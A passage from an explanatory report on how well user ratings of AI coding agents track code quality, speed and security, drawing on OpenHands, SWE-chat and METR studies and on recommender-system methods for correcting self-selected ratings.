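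OpenHands data may show a trace of this. Sessions with the model GPT-5 had 32 percent fewer user messages than sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 percent fewer code pushes (uploads to a shared repository). Chen and colleagues infer that GPT-5 users gave up earlier. Fewer messages could also mean the agent needed fewer corrections, but GPT-5's lower ratings make that less likely. These figures cover only rated sessions, so they exclude users who gave up without rating. In the conversational search study, dissatisfied users also had shorter conversations, averaging 2.6 replies, compared with 3.2 for satisfied users.

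Waiting can drive users away without affecting their ratings. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. When congestion at the model's provider slowed an answer, the delay had no detectable effect on that answer's votes. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. This looks like duration neglect, although a vote between two answers, unlike a star rating, can't reflect a delay that affects both.

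A company that asks for ratings at the end of a session also has to decide when a session has ended. Wang and colleagues point out that real conversations with coding agents can continue indefinitely. A prompt shown after an hour of inactivity may appear when the developer is no longer there to see it, and waiting until the next login misses developers who never return.

### One rating per segment or one per session

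Asking after every work segment reaches some of these users before they leave. A developer who leaves after the third failure has already seen two or three rating prompts. Asking after each segment also shows which piece of work the rating refers to. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that ratings of whole conversations can dilute the influence of the few turns that determine satisfaction. But asking this often interrupts users more, and they rate the work before they know how the parts fit together.

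Someone then has to combine the ratings. Suppose a developer gives three failed attempts two stars each and the successful fourth attempt five. The average, as OpenHands would calculate it, is 2.75, the peak-end prediction is 3.5, and the last rating is 5. Of the three, the average is best for judging how pleasant the agent was to work with, and the last rating is best for judging whether it finished the job. But the average gives a one-minute correction the same weight as an hour of building, so it doesn't measure wasted time.

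The choice of formula for combining reply ratings may make little difference. In the conversational search study, users rated every reply as well as the whole conversation, and the researchers used the reply ratings to predict which of two conversations the same user had found satisfying. The mean, the median and the lowest rating each gave the correct prediction in 86 to 87 percent of cases. Weighting the replies by their position added about one percentage point.

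Those users rated everything, however, and OpenHands users rarely do. Suppose the developer in the example answers 2 percent of prompts after a failure and 10 percent after a success. For every 100 such sessions, the company can expect six two-star ratings and ten five-star ones. These average 3.9 instead of 2.75, and no formula for combining ratings can recover the missing two-star ratings.

A company could also randomize when it asks, with some users asked after a segment, others the next day and others three weeks later. If similar users answered at each point, the differences between the groups would show how much opinions change over time. The group asked after three weeks would probably have the lowest response rate, and some of its members would have stopped using the agent by then.

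## Do ratings track whether the work was good?

The answer depends on what counts as good work, and a company can choose among several standards, each with its own gaps.

| Standard | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | The code does what the tests check | Needs that nobody wrote a test for; code that is hard to read |
| Code kept | The developer thought the code worth committing | Faults the developer didn't notice; sessions that produce no code |
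| Pull request merged | A reviewer accepted the change | The reviewer's effort; faults the reviewer didn't notice |
| Security scan | Whether the code contains known dangerous patterns | Whether the feature works; flaws that match no known pattern |
| Time saved | The work took less time than it would have without the agent | The quality of the result |
| Later maintenance | What the code costs over months or years | Which costs are the agent's fault and which are a colleague's |

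The billing program that failed to charge some customers at the end of April would have met most of these standards at first. It passed its tests, the developer kept it, and a colleague approved it. A security scan checks for vulnerabilities, so it wouldn't have found the missed charges. The fault would have counted against the agent only under the last standard, weeks after the developer gave the session five stars.

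The amount of code and the number of pull requests can also rise without more work getting done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI tools may write wordier code and that developers may split one change into several pull requests. The strength of a merge as evidence of good work depends on the reviewer. In the mature open-source projects that Becker and colleagues studied, standards were so high that merged code rarely contained mistakes. In a one-person project, the same developer merges the code and gives the star rating, so the merge adds little evidence beyond the rating.

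A coding agent can save its user time while making more work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised developers' productivity, but reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of code updates. A developer who finishes early may sincerely give five stars even if a colleague has to spend longer reviewing the code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that developers with AI tools write much more code, but their releases of new software don't increase as much.

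### Ratings, commits and pushes

Chen and colleagues found that OpenHands ratings correlated at 0.117 with the agent's use of git push (uploading code) and at 0.101 with its use of git commit (saving a version of it). With 1,747 rated sessions, neither correlation is likely to be due to chance. But squaring the correlations shows that pushes account for about 1.4 percent of the variation in ratings, and commits for about 1 percent.

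It may help to convert this into stars. The errors of Chen and colleagues' prediction models suggest that ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars, and about half of the rated sessions included a push. The difference between sessions with and without a push would then be

0.117 × 1.2 / √(0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28 stars

A company that saw only the stars could therefore say very little about whether the agent had pushed any code in a particular session.

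This doesn't prove that satisfaction and quality are almost unrelated, because noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. Let S be the user's satisfaction and Q the quality of the work. The rating Y is an imperfect measure of S, and the push Z is an imperfect measure of Q. If the errors in Y and Z are unrelated to each other and to S and Q, then

corr(Y, Z) = corr(Y, S) · corr(S, Q) · corr(Q, Z)

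Ratings are noisy because users differ in what they mean by four stars, and because one rating may cover several pieces of work. Pushes are at least as noisy, since an agent may push broken code so that a server can run the tests on it, or write excellent code and not push it because the user wanted to look at it first.

The OpenHands result is consistent with satisfaction being either a fair guide to quality or a poor one. If ratings correlated with satisfaction at 0.6, satisfaction with quality at 0.5, and quality with pushes at 0.4, satisfaction would be a fair guide to quality, and the correlation between ratings and pushes would be 0.12. If the three values were instead 0.9, 0.2 and 0.65, satisfaction would be a poor guide, but the correlation between ratings and pushes would be almost the same, at 0.117.

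The errors could also be related, which would make the correlation misleadingly high. For example, a user may add a star only because they read in the agent's closing summary that it had pushed the changes, without knowing whether the code works.

Ratings had almost no correlation with the other git actions, including git reset, which developers often use to undo work. The lack of correlation with resets is weak evidence that ratings don't track the quality of the work, because fewer than one in ten rated sessions included a reset and developers also use resets for routine tidying.

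Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated sessions and found that users' frustration usually followed from concrete failures, which is better evidence that low ratings are informative. But they don't describe a matching sample of high-rated sessions, which could contain many of the same failures. Their reading supports the claim that low-rated sessions contain real failures, but it doesn't show that sessions with real failures get low ratings. A company that relies on ratings to find failures needs that to be true as well.

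Different measures can also rank the same agents in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4, using a language model to label failures in each session. It found all seven kinds of failure less often with GPT-5. For instance, it found unfinished work in 35 percent of GPT-5's rated sessions and 46 percent of Claude's. Yet users rated GPT-5 about 7 percent lower, and its sessions less often included a push. The failure counts are probably the least reliable of these measures, because they depend on what users wrote, and GPT-5's users wrote less.

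### Ratings and benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues also sorted sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. They then calculated how much the ratings and the benchmark scores changed when one model replaced another. Their results, in percent and rounded, were:

| Type of task | Ratings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | Benchmark, same change | Ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark, same change |
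|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24 | +23 | +4 | +22 |
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic builds and tests) | +20 | −4 | +24 | +29 |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +16 | +12 | +8 | +2 |
| Fixing underspecified issues | +14 | +10 | −6 | +16 |
| Deep research | +12 | 0 | −8 | +15 |
| Administrative tasks | +4 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| Writing code from scratch | +1 | −6 | −18 | +19 |

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between changes in ratings and changes in benchmark scores for the two Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report a weak negative correlation (−0.18 in their table, −0.11 in their text). They conclude that a better benchmark score doesn't always mean a better experience for users.

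The second correlation is too fragile to support much. Recalculating it from the seven unrounded pairs in their table gives about +0.30, which is neither of the published figures and has the opposite sign. Leaving out the continuous integration tasks turns it into −0.35. (The same recalculation for the two Claude models gives 0.63, close to the published 0.66.)

Even without this discrepancy, seven task types are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval is about −0.18 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.66, and about −0.82 to 0.66 for a correlation of −0.18. The data therefore can't show that ratings agreed with benchmarks for one pair of models and disagreed for the other. The rating changes are also noisy, since some are based on as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the intervals for the overall comparisons, a change based on 35 ratings per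 model would have a margin of error of 13 to 16 points, which is larger than five of the seven rating changes for GPT-5.

The result for writing code from scratch is harder to dismiss. GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on a benchmark in which agents write whole software libraries, but users who were starting new programs rated it 18 percent lower. One possible reason is that users often work out what they want as they see the program take shape, and an agent that is better at meeting a benchmark's fixed specification could be worse at adapting to a changing one. The users' programs may also have had little in common with the benchmark's libraries.

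Benchmarks have gaps too, so a disagreement with one doesn't by itself count against ratings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. But meeting an employer's standard is closer to passing a code review than to getting a good end-of-session rating, so the result doesn't show that such ratings would be a better guide than benchmarks.

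### Code that users keep and code that is safe

Whether a developer keeps the agent's code seems a more reliable standard than a rating, because keeping bad code has consequences. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-chat*, using almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from the September 2026 version of their dataset. The sessions come from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in sequence to trace which of the agent's lines reached the commit.

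About 59 percent of all the lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself, survived into the committed code. Of the lines that remained when the agent finished, 65 percent survived. Developers deleted most of the rest and rarely reused it in another form. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 left no trace in the committed code.

The share depends heavily on whose sessions are in the data. In the April version of SWE-chat, with about 200 repositories, it was 44 percent. It has risen since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed, so the rise doesn't show whether agents improved.

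Baumann and colleagues then compared sessions by how much of the committed code the agent had written. They also ran Semgrep, which searches code for patterns known to be dangerous, on each commit's files before and after the change, and counted the new findings.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that users kept | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wrote all of it | Not applicable | 0.12 |
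| Both wrote some | 56% | 0.15 |
| The agent wrote more than 99% | 65% | 0.47 |

In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, users kept a larger share of it than in collaborative sessions, but each line was about 3.8 times as likely to introduce a security finding as a line in a commit the developer wrote alone. Ranking sessions by the share of code kept would therefore put these above the collaborative ones, while ranking them by security findings would put them last. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may keep more because the agent's code suits them better or because they examine it less closely. If the second explanation is right, a high share of kept code partly reflects less careful review.

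The comparison doesn't show that agents write less safe code than people would for the same task. Developers may give agents whole web applications, which offer many openings for attack, and write small internal changes themselves. Semgrep also only flags suspicious patterns, some of which will be harmless. Its findings are rare, at about one per 2,100 lines where the agent wrote nearly all the code and one per 8,300 where the developer did.

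A rating would probably miss these flaws too, since users can't mark an agent down for a weakness they haven't seen. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code while feeling more confident about its security. Those assistants predate today's agents. SWE-chat offers newer evidence on insecure code but does not measure developers' confidence.

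The dataset doesn't have user ratings either. A language model gave each session a success score from 0 to 100 after reading the conversation and a summary of the agent's actions. The average score is 73, and 87.5 percent of sessions score 50 or more. Human annotators gave a similar average of 78 to a sample of 100 sessions, but they were judging other people's sessions from the record. Users of Claude Code, who supplied most of the data, corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. Many sessions with high scores must therefore have included some of these objections.

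The scores also leave out some of the worst sessions. If a developer throws away everything the agent produced, the tool commits no log, so the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average would drop from 73 to 59.

A direct test would be to have experts grade the code from rated sessions without seeing the ratings. Outsiders can't do this with either dataset, because the code from OpenHands's rated sessions is private and SWE-chat, whose code is public, has no ratings.

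### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Users might seem well placed to judge whether an agent saved them time, since they did the work themselves. Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested such judgements in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. After each task they reported how long it had taken, including any changes a reviewer requested. The effect of AI was

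effect = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value would mean that AI saved time.

Developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Measured time increased by 19 percent, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

The developers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which they never saw for the same task. They hadn't lost track of the time they spent, since the time measurements came from their own reports on each task. A user who gives five stars because the agent was fast makes the same comparison with working without AI. The trial shows that this impression of speed, one of several behind a rating, can be the opposite of what happened. It doesn't show how such users would have rated the tools.

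The slowdown finding is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time when they could use AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

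METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and ratings have a similar missing-data problem. Developers who now feel faster with AI are probably right, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they overestimate how much faster they are.

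Some workers still seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

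Users could easily confuse speed with value in the same way when they rate a session. A developer who gets a dashboard in ten minutes may give five stars for the speed, even if nobody opens the dashboard again.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. Researchers could add a star rating to this design with almost no extra work, to test whether users notice a difference of that size when each has tried only one of the models.

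### What users know that tests can't measure

The evidence so far suggests that ratings are a poor substitute for tests, security scans and timing measurements, but users also know things that none of these can measure. Suppose a developer asks for a button that exports orders to a spreadsheet, and the agent builds an export system with five file formats and a settings page. The system passes every test and has no security flaws, but the developer wanted only the button and now has a settings page to maintain. A two-star rating would be fair, and it may be the only record that the agent misread the request.

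Tests also don't measure how much help the agent needed. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, while users objected to its work about fifteen times as often. One agent might ask a good question and then write the right code, while another reaches the same code after ten corrections. A test of the final code gives both the same score, but the second agent's user has had a much worse experience and can report that with a rating.

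Many sessions also have no agent code to test. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as debugging or explaining how a program works. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18 percent of all prompts. Code survival and merged pull requests can't measure the value of an explanation, so for these sessions a rating may be the most direct evidence a company has.

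Good communication may also raise ratings. When OpenHands showed users the agent's list of planned tasks, ratings rose by about 3 percent, with an interval of roughly 1 to 5 percent. Users may have liked following the work. But the agent also worked from the list, so ratings may have risen because it did a better job.

AI can also leave developers much less tired even when they finish no sooner, a benefit that measuring time can miss. METR (2026) quotes a developer who compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This might explain part of the error in the 2025 trial, if developers mistook easier work for faster work, although that is a guess.

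These arguments are strongest for what users experience directly: whether the agent understood them, how often they had to correct it, and how tiring the work was. They don't extend to security or maintenance. Ratings can become less reliable on both when users save effort, since one of the easiest ways to do that is to stop reading the agent's code. A developer who stops may find the session more pleasant and give it five stars, while knowing less about the code than a colleague who checked every line and gave three.

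## Can recommender-system methods correct for who rates?

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, learn from ratings that users chose to give. People mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, and then rate only some of them. Like the company behind a coding agent, a film site has ratings from only some users but wants to know what all of them think. The best-known corrections give more weight to ratings that users were unlikely to give. These corrections work well if the probability of a rating (the propensity) depends only on recorded facts, but if it also depends on satisfaction, they can move an average further from the truth.

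### Songs that listeners chose to rate

The clearest evidence on self-selected ratings comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could give the current song one to five stars. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a survey from August and September 2006 that gave each participant ten songs to rate, picked at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. About 35,800 listeners took part, and most of the analysis covers 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten songs from the set.

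Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs listeners had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both during normal use and in the survey, and the two ratings agreed well, so listeners hadn't simply become harsher in the survey.

Marlin and colleagues then used 400 participants to estimate the chance that a song had a rating from normal use, given the number of stars the listener would give it:

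| Stars the listener would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the song had a rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star song was about 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating, so these ratings were far from missing at random.

Listeners described their own habits quite differently. Asked how often they rated songs, 94 percent chose "very often" for songs they loved and 78 percent for songs they hated, but only 37 percent for songs they felt neutral about. Yet one-star songs hardly ever had ratings, probably because LaunchCast used earlier ratings to decide what to play, so listeners seldom heard songs they disliked. The percentages in the table combine the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it once heard.

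For coding agents, only the second of these chances affects the average over past sessions, because every logged session has already happened. The listeners' answers are therefore a better guide than the table to how developers rate, and they again suggest that people with moderate opinions don't leave ratings. But the answers are self-reported, and listeners improved their own stations by rating songs, whereas developers get nothing in return for rating a session.

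Marlin and colleagues also tested whether using the propensities improves predictions. They trained models on self-selected ratings, then had the models predict ratings of randomly chosen songs. A model that ignored the reasons for missing ratings was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. When they gave the model the five percentages from the table, the error fell 41 percent, to 0.71.

The model did much worse when it had to learn the percentages itself, even with strong hints about their values, although it still beat the model with no correction. It estimated that almost all the missing ratings were two stars, and the self-selected ratings couldn't rule this out. The large improvement depended on 400 people's ratings of randomly chosen songs.

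### Weighting ratings by their propensity

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses propensities directly. Number the sessions from 1 to N, and let π_i be the propensity of session i. As before, Y_i is the rating its user would give, and R_i is 1 if the user gives it and 0 otherwise. The company wants the average over all sessions:

θ = (1/N) Σ Y_i

It can see only the ratings with R_i = 1, and IPS divides each of them by its propensity:

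θ̂_IPS = (1/N) Σ R_i · Y_i / π_i

A rating with a propensity of 1 in 40 counts forty times, once for its own session and 39 times for similar sessions without a rating. The expected value of R_i is π_i, so the propensities cancel:

E[θ̂_IPS] = (1/N) Σ π_i · Y_i / π_i = θ

This requires the correct propensity for every session, and none can be zero. If an employer has switched the survey off, its developers' sessions have a propensity of zero, and weighting cannot recover their opinions.

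Suppose an agent has 10,000 sessions, and each user is either satisfied (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Engaged users rate often and casual users rarely. The response rates here are shares of all sessions:

| Users | Sessions | Satisfied | Response rate | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 2,000 | 80% | 15% | 300 | 240 |
| Casual | 8,000 | 60% | 2.5% | 200 | 120 |

In truth, 64 percent of users are satisfied. The raw average is 360 out of 500, or 72 percent, because engaged users account for a fifth of the sessions but three-fifths of the ratings. IPS recovers the truth:

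(240 / 0.15 + 120 / 0.025) / 10,000 = (1,600 + 4,800) / 10,000 = 64%

The price is a larger random error. If users decide independently whether to rate, the variance is

Var(θ̂_IPS) = (1/N²) Σ Y_i² · (1 − π_i) / π_i

which grows quickly as propensities approach zero. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points for IPS and 1.9 for the raw average. About 95 percent of the IPS variance comes from the casual users, whose ratings each count forty times.

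Part of this error arises because IPS divides by the fixed number N. Suppose 240 casual users happen to respond instead of 200, with the same 60 percent satisfied. The weights then add up to 11,600 sessions, although only 10,000 exist, and IPS gives 73.6 percent. Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead:

θ̂_SN = (Σ R_i · Y_i / π_i) / (Σ R_i / π_i)

This gives 63.4 percent for the same ratings. It has a small bias that shrinks as the number of ratings grows, but its standard deviation in the example is only 2.8 points.

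A company can also accept some bias to reduce variance. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recommendations as Treatments* that overestimating very small propensities may help if it reduces variance by more than it adds in bias. Without this adjustment, a single user with a propensity of 1 in 5,000 could outweigh a hundred others.

### Adding predicted ratings

The doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction for every session, including those without a rating, and then uses the weighted ratings to correct the predictions. If m(X) is the predicted rating for a session with the record X, and π̂(X) is its estimated propensity, the estimate is

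θ̂_DR = (1/N) Σ [ m(X_i) + R_i · (Y_i − m(X_i)) / π̂(X_i) ]

Suppose a crude model predicts 70 percent satisfaction for everybody. Among the users who respond, the engaged ones are 10 points more satisfied than predicted, and the casual ones 10 points less. With correct propensities, the estimator adjusts the two groups to 80 and 60 percent, and the total is again 64 percent. If instead the predictions are right (80 and 60 percent) but the propensities are wrong, the differences between ratings and predictions average zero in each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

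If ratings are missing at random, the bias for sessions with the record X is a product of two errors:

bias(X) = (π(X) / π̂(X) − 1) · (E[Y | X] − m(X))

The bias is zero if either the propensity error or the prediction error is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. It is also small when both errors are small. For example, if the true propensity is 10 percent higher than the estimate and the prediction is wrong by 10 points, the bias is one point.

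Wang, Zhang, Sun and Qi brought this estimator to recommender systems in *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019). Both models are usually somewhat wrong. In *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, Kweon (2024) analysed how poor calibration of the two models limits the estimator. A propensity model is well calibrated if, for example, users rate 3 percent of the sessions to which it assigns a 3 percent propensity. A coding-agent company can check this because it knows which sessions have ratings, but it can check the predicted ratings only on rated sessions.

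The doubly robust estimator reduces random error only if the predictions are good. In the example, even predicting each group's average exactly leaves the standard deviation at 2.8 points, the same as for self-normalised IPS, because satisfaction varies widely within each group. The OpenHands prediction model explained about 8 percent of the variation in ratings. If propensities were roughly equal, predictions of that quality would reduce the standard deviation by only about 4 percent.

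### Tests on films, songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues used IPS to measure how well a recommender predicts ratings. They kept the same formulas but replaced each rating with its prediction error.

The researchers began with 100,000 ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users. They filled in the missing ratings with a model and adjusted them to a realistic distribution, to get a rating they could treat as true for every pair of user and film. Then they hid 95 percent of these ratings, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to remain visible than a four- or five-star one.

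Next they compared sets of predictions whose errors they knew. One set predicted five stars for some one-star films, giving an average error of 0.102 stars. Another predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films, giving an average error of 0.026. From the visible ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. IPS estimated both errors correctly. This confirms that IPS works when the propensities are known, as they were here because the researchers had chosen them.

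Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate the propensities for real ratings. They trained recommenders on ratings of items that users had chosen, with and without propensity weights, and tested them on ratings of items assigned at random.

| Data | Source of the propensities | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | Rating value, with help from a random sample | 1.891 | 0.989 |
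| Coats in a simulated shop | Recorded facts about shoppers and coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

For the songs, they used Bayes' rule to work out how the propensity depends on the rating itself:

P(R = 1 | Y = y) = P(Y = y | R = 1) · P(R = 1) / P(Y = y)

Both terms in the numerator can be estimated from the self-selected ratings. The denominator is the share of all songs that listeners would give y stars, which can be estimated only from the ratings of randomly chosen songs. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5 percent of those random-song ratings, about 2,700, to estimate it.

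For the coats, 290 online workers each looked through 300 coats and picked the one they most wanted to buy, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The propensity model was based on recorded facts such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour, and needed no random sample. Weighting reduced the squared error by 9 percent, compared with 48 percent for the songs.

The random sample may not explain the whole difference, because the two cases also differ in how the ratings arose. Every worker in the coat study had to rate 24 coats, so nobody could stay silent out of indifference, and there may have been less bias to remove. A coding-agent company that has only logs is still in the same position as the coat study, except that its users don't have to rate.

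### How a correction can make matters worse

If, in the same example, satisfied casual users responded in 2 percent of sessions and dissatisfied ones in 3.25 percent, the overall response rate for casual users would still be 2.5 percent. Their 200 ratings would include 96 positive ones instead of 120, but the true satisfaction rate across all users would still be 64 percent.

| Casual users who respond | Raw average | IPS |
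|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and dissatisfied equally often | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Dissatisfied more often | 67.2% | 54.4% |

IPS is now wrong by 9.6 points and the raw average by 3.2, because the raw average contains two biases that partly cancel. Engaged users supply too many of the ratings, which raises the raw average by 8 points. Among casual users, dissatisfied people are more likely to rate, so casual users appear 48 percent satisfied instead of 60. Casual users supply two-fifths of the ratings, so this 12-point error lowers the raw average by 4.8 points.

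IPS removes the first bias completely by restoring casual users to their true share of four-fifths. But this also doubles the effect of their error to 9.6 points, with nothing left to offset it.

Weighting can still help in such cases. If satisfied casual users responded in 3 percent of sessions and dissatisfied ones in 1.75 percent, both biases would push the average up. The raw average would be 76.8 percent and IPS would give 73.6 percent, which is closer to the truth but still 9.6 points too high. A company would have to know the direction of the hidden bias to tell whether weighting had helped.

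The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem. If π̂(X) is the correct average propensity for sessions with the record X, its bias for those sessions is

bias(X) = Cov(π(X, Y), Y | X) / π̂(X)

The prediction m(X) no longer appears in the error, so a better prediction model would not change it. For the casual users, the covariance between propensity and satisfaction is −0.003, and dividing this by 0.025 gives the error of −12 points.

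*PUID* (Li, 2026) gives the general result for hidden confounders, which are unrecorded facts that affect both whether people rate and what they think. With hidden confounders, IPS and doubly robust estimates are biased even if the propensity model is exactly right about the recorded facts. The estimates are unbiased if the propensities also account for the hidden facts. In the example, weights based on 2 and 3.25 percent would recover 64 percent, but the company could assign them to the silent users' group in the right proportions only if it knew how satisfaction affects the decision to respond.

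The company cannot discover this from its data either. It would see the same 2.5 percent response rate, with 48 percent of the ratings positive, if 48 percent of all casual users were satisfied and everyone responded at the same rate. Statisticians would call the satisfaction rate unidentifiable, because different values of it would produce the same data.

### Assumptions that stand in for the missing answers

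Some recommender methods get around this by assuming more. Zhang, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, describe the tendency to respond, z, and the opinion, y, as

z = g(X) + U

y = h(X) + V

where a rating appears only if z is above zero. U and V are the unrecorded influences on responding and on opinion. Zhang and colleagues assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, ratings are missing at random. If it is negative, displeased users respond more often than their records would suggest.

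The method estimates ρ along with the model's other parameters by finding the values that make the observed data most likely. If people's opinions affect whether they respond, the ratings they leave are skewed, and the method can detect this by comparing them with the symmetric distribution it assumes. But star ratings are also skewed because they stop at five and many users click five for anything that works. For coding sessions, the method could wrongly attribute a cluster of five-star ratings to differences in who responded.

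Li instead assumes that hidden confounders matter little where recorded facts predict well who will respond. This is plausible in the extreme case, because if the log determined exactly who rates, satisfaction would have no further influence. But some sessions would then have no chance of a rating, so IPS would have no ratings to represent them. Where only a few percent of users respond and the log barely separates them from the rest, the assumption gives little reason to dismiss hidden confounders. Li therefore calculates worst cases over a range of possible propensities, which gives bounds rather than a single estimate.

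Both methods might improve a recommender without accurately estimating its users' average opinion. A recommender needs to put items in the right order for each person. If it overestimates every user's ratings by half a star, everyone still gets the same recommendations, but an estimate of average satisfaction based on those predictions would be half a star too high.

### Thumbs on language-model answers

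In 2026, several researchers applied these ideas to language models. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to estimate the share of good answers from a small number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They sorted about 10,000 model answers into 18 topics and treated GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. By those scores, 62.5 percent of the answers were good. They then simulated users, with satisfied users responding 2 to 12 percent of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users responding up to ten times as often.

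| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% |
| Raw average | 26.2% |
| IPS by topic | 37.9% |
| Model in which satisfaction affects response, with vague assumptions | 30.0% |
| The same model with informed assumptions about response rates | 54.8% |

Inverse propensity scoring helped because it corrected for differences in response rates between topics, but it couldn't correct for those between satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic. A more flexible model didn't help by itself, because each topic supplies only two numbers, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones, and the model has to estimate three: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users.

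The informed model succeeded because Morandi and Viswanathan started it with response rates close to the simulation's. Their typical value for satisfied users was 7 percent, the exact middle of the simulation's range. They expected dissatisfied users to respond about 2.5 times as often, compared with a typical value of about 3.2 in the simulation. In a version where dissatisfied users responded no more often than satisfied ones, the model was off by 12.5 points and IPS by only 0.2.

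A company can't calculate these rates from its own feedback data, because the data shows how many users left a rating but not how many satisfied users left none. Morandi and Viswanathan disagree, arguing that any company can do so.

In 50 repetitions of the simulation, the informed model's 95 percent interval always contained the true value, but it was typically about 40 percentage points wide. Few changes to a coding agent would have an effect large enough to detect with so wide an interval.

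### Reward models that allow for silence

Other work corrects the training of reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study implicit feedback such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

copy = liked · active

Here "liked" is 1 if the user likes the answer, and "active" is 1 if the user would act on liking it in this situation. A developer may like an explanation of a bug and still have no reason to copy it, so treating every uncopied answer as a failure would train the reward model to give low scores to some answers that users liked.

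ImplicitRM trains one model to predict liking and another to predict activity, then divides each uncopied answer among the possible explanations. Suppose the models predict a 60 percent chance that a user likes an answer and a 30 percent chance that the user is active. The chance of a copy is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If no copy arrives, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

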